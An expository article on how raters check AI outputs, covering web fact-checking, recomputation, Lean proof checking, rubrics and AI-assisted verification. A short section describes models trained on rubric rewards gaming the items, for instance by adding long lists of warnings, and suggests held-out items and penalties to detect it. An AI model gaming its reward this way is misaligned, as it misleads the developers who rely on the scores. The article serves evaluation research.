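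GPQA's questions are different because the answer has to be worked out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) shows how researchers can create such questions. For one experiment, they reworded questions about law and surgery and added irrelevant details until Google no longer returned the originals. Participants could still look up the legal rule but had to know which rule applied. Other questions involved translating Lojban, a constructed language. A search for "krixa" brings up a dictionary entry about crying out, but translating a sentence also requires grammar.

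Raters may also need expertise to judge the page they find. *DeepStress* (2026) generated documents that were meant to look trustworthy or untrustworthy, and to be accurate or inaccurate. Three people labeled a sample of 50, and their labels matched the intended ones 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness but 85.5% for factual accuracy. Some of the factual errors in the documents were obvious to someone who knew the topic but plausible to anyone else. When a page looks reliable but is wrong, a rater who doesn't know the topic may have only its appearance to judge by.

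Experts can also struggle to check claims. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in fields where each had published. They hid test claims with known answers among the others, and four-fifths of the test claims contained an error. Working unassisted, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. This means they misjudged between about a quarter and a half of the errors, depending on how they did on the error-free claims. Checking one such claim can take hours because it may require reading and comparing several whole papers.

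The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence that others had gathered. In each of four further rounds, an AI checker challenged existing labels and gave its reasons, and a specialist decided which side had the stronger case. Accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. The improvement wasn't entirely due to the specialists, because the checkers also became more capable from round to round. Still, the result suggests that much of the specialists' difficulty was in finding and organizing the evidence.

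Recording the source's address and the passage behind each verdict lets other people review it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* had its annotators record both, and two more people then relabeled 50 claims using the recorded passages. All the factuality labels matched on 94% of the claims. This is good evidence that people interpret the passages in the same way, but it doesn't show whether the first annotators found the right passages. Checking that would require someone to repeat the search from the beginning.

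A rating form also needs an option for claims that the search didn't settle. Without it, raters who find nothing must either accept a claim they couldn't confirm or flag one that may be true. The option also suits contentious claims, where a model can find a source for one side and present that side's view as fact. The rater can then judge whether the answer acknowledges the dispute.

Raters can check some claims without a source or an expert. One example from Menick and colleagues is the claim that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Probably nobody has published that figure, but a rater with the articles could use a short program to count how many contain the word.

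## Calculators and proof checkers

Counting the articles that contain "foam" is an example of recomputation, in which the rater works out a figure again instead of looking for someone who has published it. Calculators, spreadsheets and short programs can do this for arithmetic, unit conversions, statistics from a table and algebraic identities. AI judges can also run code to check mathematics. These invented claims all pass a calculator check, but each leaves the rater with something else to decide:

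| Claim | Calculation that confirms it | What the calculation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout went from 40% to 50%, a rise of 25% | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | Whether the question asked for percentage points, in which case the rise is 10 |
| A 10-gallon tank holds 37.9 liters | 10 × 3.785 = 37.85 | Whether these are US gallons, since 10 imperial gallons are 45.5 liters |
| The standard deviation of 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 is 2 | √(32 ÷ 8) = 2 | Whether the numbers are a whole group or a sample, for which the usual formula gives 2.14 |

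The last row could also lead a rater to mark a correct answer as wrong, because a spreadsheet that uses the sample formula will give 2.14.

### Right arithmetic, wrong setup

Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and a model is asked for the original price. It writes that 20% of 80 is 16, so the jacket used to cost 80 + 16 = $96. A calculator confirms both steps. But the shop took the 20% off the original price, not the sale price, and 20% off $96 leaves $76.80. The original price was 80 ÷ 0.8 = $100.

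Putting the answer back into the problem showed that it was wrong, while repeating the model's steps only produced the same answer again. The model may have chosen the wrong calculation, so the rater should start from the problem statement.

Repeating the steps is even less useful if the model has already used a calculator. LaMDA, a dialogue model Google described in a 2022 paper, is an early example. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), it had a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system. Google used labeled interactions with crowdworkers to train it to write queries for these tools and refine its answers with the results. If such a model sent the wrong sum, "80 + 16", to its calculator, a rater who repeated the calculation would also get 96. Seeing the query would help the rater more, because the mistake is in the query.

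### Checking by substitution

Substitution can also test an identity, which is a claim that two expressions are equal for every value of $x$. Suppose a model expands a cube like this:

$$(x+2)^3 = x^3 + 6x^2 + 10x + 8$$

At $x = 1$, the left side is 27 and the right side is 25. This single mismatch proves the claim false, and the rater doesn't need to know how to expand a cube to find it. A match is weaker evidence, since both sides equal 8 at $x = 0$ even though the model should have written $12x$ instead of $10x$.

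The two sides differ by $2x$, which is zero only at $x = 0$. More generally, a polynomial of degree $d$ that isn't zero everywhere is zero for at most $d$ values of $x$. If a rater picks $x$ at random from $N$ different values, the chance of missing a false identity is therefore limited:

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{d}{N}$$

Here $d$ can be the highest power of $x$ on either side. For the cube and 1,000 possible values, the chance is at most 3 in 1,000, or 9 in a million with two independent picks. The bound holds only if the rater picks the value at random and does the arithmetic exactly, so it doesn't apply to a rater who tries 0 because it is easy. It also holds for several variables if the rater picks a value for each one this way and $d$ is the highest total power in any term.

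A rater's program can also check a product of matrices, which are tables of numbers, without recomputing it. To check whether $AB = C$, the program picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether $A(Br)$ equals $Cr$. A wrong product passes each round with a probability of at most 1 in 2, so it passes ten independent rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while each round takes about three million.

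Substitution can't show that an answer is complete. If a model solves $x^2 = 5x - 6$ and reports only $x = 2$, that value satisfies the equation, but so does $x = 3$.

### What a proof checker verifies

Random substitution leaves a small chance of error, and most mathematical claims aren't polynomial identities. Proof checkers can handle a much wider range of claims. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from Lean's axioms, definitions and earlier results. Lean can prove the cube identity for every integer at once if $12x$ replaces $10x$.

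The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so the rater doesn't have to read the proof or trust its author. The rater still has to decide whether the formal statement of the theorem, including the definitions it uses, means the same thing as the original claim. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, but checking them requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

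The rater also needs to know that the kernel checked the whole proof. Lean lets authors leave gaps with the placeholder `sorry` and add their own axioms, which it accepts without proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) also describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success without the usual verification. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The paper recommends using a patched version and listing the axioms behind each proof.

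### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone wants to prove that a shop can never make a loss, which is obviously false. Lean accepts this proof:

```
theorem no_loss (income costs : Nat) : 0 ≤ income - costs :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

`Nat` means that income and costs are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The theorem is true of this subtraction but doesn't rule out a loss. If the author had used integers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and no valid proof would exist. A rater can catch the problem by substituting numbers for income and costs and evaluating `(2 - 3 : Nat)` in Lean, which prints 0.

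Contradictory assumptions are another problem, because any conclusion follows from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in a benchmark problem about repeating sequences. The problem assumed that no smaller number was a period of the sequence, but its wording made this impossible, so a trivial proof was enough. In another case, the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Lean version was weaker than the one he had intended, which nobody noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof.

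*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of problems stated in Lean, lists other causes, such as misplaced brackets, missing assumptions and confusion between "for every" and "there is". Sometimes the formal statement matches its source, but the source contains a typo.

To find such faults, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the software proved there was a fault, for instance by finding a counterexample. These counts aren't error rates, because many versions share the same problems and half of the 398 were unsound axioms or placeholders in a single benchmark.

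The faults can distort ratings in either direction. A statement that is too weak makes a model look better than it is, as a weak test does, and an unprovable one makes it look worse, as a broken test does. Two models solved none of 20 unprovable statements. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other two.

Proofs about software have the same weakness. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts the faults in formal descriptions of 80 programming problems. Features of Lean such as truncated subtraction affected 48 of them, and 21 misstated what the program was supposed to do. A program could be proved to meet such a description and still be wrong.

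### How experts check formal statements

Experts usually put each formal statement beside its source and judge whether the two mean the same thing. Four specialists in mathematical optimization did this with 20 papers for *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system that translates whole research papers. Most statements were faithful, but the translations of seven papers contained 21 that weren't. Lean had accepted all of the code, which contained no placeholders.

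Experts miss some errors too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that its team wrote and reviewed by hand. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes, and confirmed errors in 11 of its formalisations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also reports that the *Formal Conjectures* collection had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had merged 511 corrections. Those figures don't give an error rate either, since one statement may need several corrections and others may contain undiscovered mistakes.

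Lean sometimes catches errors that human reviewers miss. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests translations of 227 textbook statements, most of the reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean showed to be unfaithful. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, attempts to write proofs sometimes exposed faults that an earlier equivalence check had missed.

AI auditors find many errors but may also raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The newer models in the Annals audit may be more precise, though the 11 confirmed mistakes don't show how many false alarms the team dismissed. *M2F* (2026), another translation system, uses AI reviewers only to decide what needs attention, because they may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statements.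 A human expert makes the final decision. The expert's audit of the textbook statements required no corrections, which is encouraging, but human review can also miss errors. The Annals team had finished its human review before the AI audit found the 11 faulty statements.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain issues.

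The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

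In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi points out that the three manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. This fits OpenAI's warning, and a sign error is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. But it doesn't show how much safer the results with Lean proofs are, because nobody had reviewed both groups equally closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

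Lean proofs may also be missing where a reviewer needs them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his specialty, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have let reviewers start with the statements and leave the long proofs for later.

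### When the paper and its Lean proof differ

A written proof can be wrong even when Lean accepts a proof of the same claim. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the true claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The written proof in their example wrongly factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When they asked ChatGPT to put this proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. A rater who took Lean's acceptance as approval of the written proof would have missed the error. Substituting $x = 0$ reveals it, since the polynomial equals 1 and the wrong factorization equals −1.

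Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a Lean proof with the paper. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to control the result, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, the bound and the argument for it both differ. They also argue that no program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text, but raters can't infer from a limit on the hardest cases how often ordinary translations fail.

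They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the Lean proof doesn't verify the argument in the paper.

Reviewers can compare a formal proof's argument with the original. For *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), 14 researchers and students familiar with Lean judged formal versions of proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. Each reviewer saw the textbook proof beside two anonymous versions in random order and could inspect the state of the proof at every line. They rated how closely each version followed the textbook's steps.

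In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof in the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. A rater who only has to judge whether the theorem is true can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions, but a rater judging the paper still has to follow its argument.

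## Checklists and rubrics

Running a program or checking a proof answers a narrow question, but many ratings depend on a broad one, such as whether an answer is good. Raters may disagree on the broad question only because they have different qualities in mind. A checklist replaces it with specific yes-or-no questions that a rater can answer by reading closely, running the code or searching for a source. A rubric is a checklist that assigns points to each item.

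### From a broad question to a score

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get mold off my bathroom grout? I have bleach and vinegar." A rater compares two answers on six items worth one point each:

| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it explain how to apply the cleaner? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give a time to leave the cleaner on? | Yes | No |
| Does it tell the user to rinse the grout? | Yes | Yes |
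| Does it explain how to keep the mold from coming back? | Yes | No |
| Does it give the steps in order? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it under 150 words? | No | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

Answer A wins, but none of the items covers the toxic chlorine gas that bleach and vinegar give off when mixed. The rater adds a seventh item, worth three points, for a warning not to mix them. Only B contains the warning, so B now wins 7 to 5 out of a possible 9.

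In general, if $x_i$ is 1 when an output meets item $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the number of points for that item, the score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Which answer ranks higher depends on how many points the warning is worth, as well as on whether the checklist includes it. If the warning were worth only one point, A and B would tie at 5 out of 7. Even at three points, adding three minor items that only A meets would put A ahead again, 8 to 7. Adding up points lets small merits make up for a dangerous omission. The rater can prevent this by making the warning a requirement, so that an answer without it fails whatever else it contains. But then a single mistaken "no" on that item rejects a good answer.

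The wording of the items matters too. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) collects advice from earlier research on code review checklists. Each item should require a specific answer, items should be grouped by topic, and the list should cover only relevant issues. Each item should also state its scope, such as "for each method", so that reviewers don't have to keep large amounts of code in mind. "Is the answer accurate and clear?" is a poor item because an answer can be accurate but unclear.

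### Who writes the items

Experts can include requirements that an ordinary rater wouldn't think of. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, has rubrics written by physicians. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped to develop it. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. Newer models have probably improved on these scores, but an average over many items and conversations can still hide such failures, much as the first total for answer A hid the missing warning.

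Few developers can pay experts to write a new list for every request, but a model can write one cheaply. In TICK, a method that Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions about whether a response does what the user asked. This works well for requirements stated in the instruction, but the model may leave out unstated ones, such as the warning about chlorine gas. A rater who doesn't know about the gas won't notice the omission.

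Raters can also write their own items, but they should do so before reading the outputs. Otherwise they may choose items that favor the answer they already like. A list written in advance can't include every fault, so the form also needs a space for other problems.

### Whether raters agree more

Cook and colleagues tested their generated checklists with people scoring models' responses to real users' requests. Agreement between raters rose from 0.194 without the checklists to 0.256 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters still disagreed a great deal even with the checklists. A checklist with a missing item can also lead raters to agree on the wrong score.

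Splitting up the output itself has a larger effect. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge whether a long summary is faithful to its source. They first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% had not asked people to evaluate any of the summaries. Most of the others had asked for one judgment of the whole summary.

Krishna and colleagues compared such overall ratings with a finer method, in which they divided each summary into short units, usually clauses, and raters judged whether the source supported each one. The score was the percentage of supported units. Three people rated each of 120 summaries with each method. Some summarized science fiction stories and others biomedical papers. The table shows how far the raters' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

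| Summaries | One overall rating | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The comparison for stories is the least certain because Krishna and colleagues took the overall ratings from an earlier project, so both the raters and the method differed. For the biomedical papers, where the gain was smaller, they collected both kinds of rating themselves.

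Part of the gain comes from averaging. Suppose each rater misjudges 10% of clauses at random. In a summary of 20 clauses, these mistakes give the score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 20} \approx 0.067$, or about 7 points out of 100. With five clauses, the standard deviation would be about 13 points. Averaging helps only if the mistakes are independent, as with pooling the students' answers in APEL.

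Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order, so a developer who only wants to know which system is best on average may not need the finer judgments. Those judgments are more useful for comparing individual summaries and locating errors. They also gave more precise estimates of how well automatic metrics match human judgment.

Judging every clause takes a lot of work. Krishna and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each rater had judged a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of the summaries was close to the ranking from all the clauses, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78–0.89 (1 means the same order), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%. Sampling works less well for a nearly perfect summary. If one of its 20 clauses is wrong, a rater who judges half has a 50% chance of missing the error, and three raters with independently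 chosen halves have a 12.5% chance of all missing it.

Highlighting the relevant part of the source for raters helped them little. In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 summaries and left another 50 unchanged. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly without highlights and 92% with them, even when the highlights were hand-picked. For the first five clauses, the median time per clause fell from 116 seconds to 85 with automatic highlights and 60 with hand-picked ones, but over the whole task the automatic highlights made raters slightly slower. Most of the raters said they had to read the whole source anyway, and they often searched it for names and other keywords. They had to search hardest when a clause was wrong, because no passage supported it.

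Clause-by-clause judgment also fails to detect omissions. The items come from the summary, so a summary that leaves out the ending of a story can still score 100%. Krishna and colleagues measured only faithfulness, and a rater who also cares about coverage needs a second list based on the source. Krishna and colleagues also gave every clause equal weight, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong adjective.

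### Marking errors before giving a score

Translation researchers have combined detailed checks with an overall judgment. In Error Span Annotation, the rater highlights each faulty part of a translation and marks it as minor or major, using a separate tag for anything missing. The rater then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. In one example, a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard was translated into German as one about cabbages, kale and lard, and the rater gave it 17.

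Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, compared this method with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained experts also sort each error into a detailed set of categories. In MQM, a formula produces the overall score instead of the rater, subtracting five points for each major error and one for each minor error. Kocmi and colleagues had different groups of annotators use the two methods on the same English-to-German translations, then asked annotators to repeat the work two months later.

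| | Error Span Annotation | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage, averaged over annotators | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Agreement between groups, Pearson correlation | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between groups, Kendall correlation | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Same annotators two months later, Pearson | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same annotators two months later, Kendall | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while the Kendall correlation compares only their order. Error Span Annotation was about 30% faster and did better on three of the four measures of agreement. The paper's text says it did better on all four, but the last row contradicts this. The comparison between groups also favors Error Span Annotation because its two groups used the same interface, while the MQM figures compare the new annotations with an earlier set from a different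 interface, whose annotators had marked over six times as many errors.

Both methods ranked 94.9% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as that earlier set did. This is the strongest result for Error Span Annotation, because its annotators needed no MQM training and the MQM experts cost twice as much per hour. Kocmi and colleagues tested only one language pair, but professional translators soon used the method on the outputs of the WMT 2024 translation competition, a larger dataset of nearly 50,000 outputs according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025).

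The final score contained information that the highlighted errors did not. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored the score and applied the MQM formula to the highlighted errors, the results matched the earlier annotations less well. They also planted errors by replacing part of some translations with random words. Annotators using Error Span Annotation highlighted only 56% of these errors but gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, so many had evidently noticed damage that they didn't mark. MQM annotators marked more of the planted errors (76%), but the damaged version got a worse score only 78% of the time. An overall rating at the end of a checklist may likewise capture problems that raters notice but don't record under the individual items.

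### What software inspectors found

Before AI models wrote code, software engineers spent decades testing whether checklists help people find faults. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) studied 48 computer science graduate students who worked in teams to inspect requirements, the documents that describe what a program should do. Some received only a general list of fault types and read however they liked. Others also had a checklist compiled from several companies' lists, with questions such as whether all interfaces were clearly defined. A third group used "scenarios", step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault, and each team member had a different one.

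Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the known faults than the other teams. Using a checklist was no better than reading without one. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* and got the same result. The known faults, 42 in one document and 26 in the other, were natural ones the researchers had found, not planted ones that might have been unusually easy to spot.

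Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and come with no method for answering them. To decide whether all interfaces are clearly defined, an inspector has to work out what to compare with what. A scenario might tell the inspector to list every input, find each place the document uses it, and check that the units match. But in the experiment, the scenarios also divided the work among the team, while everyone with a checklist looked for everything. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, so a single rater who replaces a checklist with a procedure may gain less than the teams did.

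Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested more specific guidance. Their 67 participants worked for a software company in India, and most did not regularly review code. They looked for defects in three changes to a text editor. One group had no guidance, another had an 18-item checklist beside the code, and a third had a guided checklist that highlighted one piece of code at a time and showed only the relevant items. The researchers had made sure that each defect related to at least one checklist item. The table shows the average percentage of defects each group found.

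| Task | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, 3 defects | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A, 9 defects | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B, 10 defects | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The researchers found no strong relationship between guidance and performance, though there were some signs of a benefit. In the small change, the guided checklist was associated with finding more defects (p < 0.05 in a regression). In large change B, people with the ordinary checklist found defects faster and reported less mental load. But neither kind of guidance helped in large change A, and the researchers ran enough tests that a few significant results could have arisen by chance.

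The low scores make any difference hard to detect. In each task, at least half of the participants found no defects, and 39 of the 67 had already worked more than eight hours that day. Experienced, rested reviewers might benefit more from the same list. A few slow participants account for part of the extra time with the guided checklist, since the medians were 53 minutes with it and 42 without guidance.

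### Ticking without checking

Participants with the guided checklist could not continue until they had marked each item as checked. They still missed more than 90% of the defects, although the checklist had an item relevant to every defect. A tick showed only that someone had clicked, so the finished lists would have misled a supervisor about how carefully the group had checked the code.

Some people may have clicked through without looking, and others may have looked but not recognized the defect. A form can help with the first problem by asking for evidence that is hard to give without checking. The rater could paste in the sentence that tells the user to rinse the grout, or enter what the program returned for an empty input. "No" answers need something different, because the rater can't quote a missing sentence.

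Planted errors, like the random words that Kocmi and colleagues inserted into translations, show whether raters are paying attention. Some should be as subtle as real errors, since anyone who reads the text at all will notice a string of random words. A careful rater who keeps missing one type of planted error needs training or a more detailed procedure.

### Checklists for AI judges

Checklists don't reliably improve AI judges' verdicts. Cook and colleagues found that an AI judge agreed exactly with human preferences 52.2% of the time when it answered a generated checklist, compared with 46.4% when it scored the response directly. But *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that generated checklists did not always help. Even the unhelpful items often overlapped with items that people had written. This could mean that people write poor items,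 or that their overall judgments don't follow the criteria they say they use. The paper's tests covered one English dataset for comparing pairs of outputs and another for scoring single outputs, so the results may differ on other tasks.

A judge can also answer the items correctly but weight them wrongly. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, using a method called TRACE. They took developers' choices between two AI suggestions in three situations: completing code in a file, editing code on request, and chatting about code. Thirteen AI judges then chose between the same suggestions.

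To build a rubric, a model described the differences between suggestions, people added criteria of their own, and a model merged the two lists. A model then gave each pair a value $s_i$ for each item: −1 if suggestion A met it better, 1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. Mittal and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each item influenced the choices:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{chooses B})}{P(\text{chooses A})} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

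They fitted this model once to the developers' choices and again to each judge's. A judge whose $\beta_i$ is larger than the developers' gives item $i$ too much weight.

Suppose suggestion A is clearer and B handles errors better. A developer gives clarity a weight of 0.8 and error handling a weight of 0.2, a judge does the reverse, and $\beta_0$ is zero for both. The sum is −0.6 for the developer, who has a 35% chance of choosing B, and 0.6 for the judge, who has a 65% chance of choosing it. They agree about both items but favor different suggestions.

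Mittal and colleagues found eight items whose weights differed significantly between judges and developers. In code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code fit its purpose and too little to clarity. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges favor qualities they can verify from the code they are given, while developers also know their team's conventions.

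The best judge in each situation matched the developers only 6–18 percentage points more often than chance. Even these figures exclude every case where the judge changed its choice when the two suggestions swapped places, which happened often. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people who reviewed 30 examples from each situation matched the original developer's choice only 67–83% of the time. The judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have replaced. A model also decided which suggestion met each item better, so its mistakes could distort the weights. As on BigCodeArena, the preferences don't establish which suggestion is correct.

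If the ratings are supposed to reflect what users want, a developer can estimate a rubric's weights from users' choices, as Mittal and colleagues did. This would be a bad way to set the weight of the chlorine gas warning, because users who don't know about the danger may prefer the answer that leaves it out.

### Overlapping items

Overlapping items count the same quality twice. Suppose the list for the grout question included one item about preventing mold and another about keeping the bathroom dry. Answer A could earn two points with a single sentence about opening a window. Adding items to make a rubric more thorough can therefore give some qualities more weight than intended.

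The MQM formula has a similar problem. In one example from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation uses the verb for entering data where it needs the one for entering a place. Correcting it means changing two separate words, so the annotator marked two errors and the formula would subtract points for both. The formula also penalizes length. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage repeated twice scores −20, although its quality is the same.

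To find overlaps, a developer can score a sample of outputs and look for pairs of items that nearly always get the same answer as each other. These may be duplicates, in which case merging them or splitting the points between them restores the intended weight. But they may also measure separate qualities that good answers usually share. To check, the developer can try to write an output that meets one item and fails the other.

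### Systems trained to satisfy the list

When developers use a rubric as the reward in training, the model learns whatever earns a "yes". If the item on bleach is worth three points, the model may add a long list of warnings to every answer about cleaning, and users might stop reading them, including the one that matters. The model may also neglect qualities that no item covers, which is the danger that Leike and colleagues saw in dividing up an evaluation. If an AI judge supplies the reward, training also reflects how the judge weighs different qualities. The chat judges tested by Mittal and colleagues would push a model toward longer explanations than developers want.

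A model's checklist score can rise because its answers are improving or because it is only getting better at meeting the items. Developers can find out which by writing more items than they need and keeping some out of training. If the score rises from 60% to 90% on the items used in training, but only from 60% to 65% on the others, most of the gain is specific to the training items. The two sets need similar difficulty and subject matter, or the comparison could mislead.

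Subtracting points for things an answer should not do can also limit gaming. An item that subtracts two points for irrelevant warnings makes the long list less useful for raising the score. But the developer has to foresee the trick, and a model may find another one. An overall score doesn't require that foresight if a person gives it after going through the items, as in Error Span Annotation. If raters start giving low overall scores to answers that meet every item, the developer can read those answers to find the missing item.

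## Tools combined with an AI assistant's verdict

An AI assistant can search the web or run a program for raters and pass on some of what it finds. Suppose a chatbot has written that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". An assistant that looks this up could show the rater the search results, a few quotes from them, an argument based on the quotes, or just the verdict "accurate". The rater still has to compare quotes with the claim, but can accept a verdict without checking anything.

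In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these kinds of help by giving each to a separate group of raters.

### An assistant that searches the web

The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the correct one.

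The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence for and against each one, and selects the most relevant quotes. A program compares these quotes word for word with the search results. The assistant then explains whether the quotes support each claim and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

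The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the final one, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 outputs call a sentence accurate and 13 call it inaccurate, the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 20/33, or 0.61. Verdicts with higher confidence were more often right, so the score was a fairly good guide.

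On its own, the assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Crowdworkers who did their own research averaged 75.1%, and their majority vote was correct on 80.6% of the sentences.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

People did worse overall but better on the sentences where the assistant was unsure. For 280 sentences, its confidence was 0.62 or lower. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 71.3%. The researchers therefore combined the two, using the raters' votes for these 280 sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the other 1,638, of which about 92.4% were right:

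$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} \approx 0.893$$

The combination was right on 89.3% of the sentences, significantly better than the assistant's 87.7%. Even if the raters had judged all 280 sentences correctly, the combination would have been right on only about 93.5%, because nobody reviews the sentences where the assistant is confident but wrong.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

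### What ten groups of raters saw

The researchers then asked whether the assistant could also help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unassisted. Eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, which could include its search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw a "debate" between two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned all the assisted groups that the information could be misleading.

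Showing raters the search results and selected quotes, without any reasoning or verdicts, was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Individual ratings were right 73.3% of the time with this help, compared with 69.3% with no assistance (p = 0.023). The paper's appendix gives the unassisted figure as 67.3%, which fits better with the separate results for right and wrong verdicts, so the gain may have been six points instead of four.

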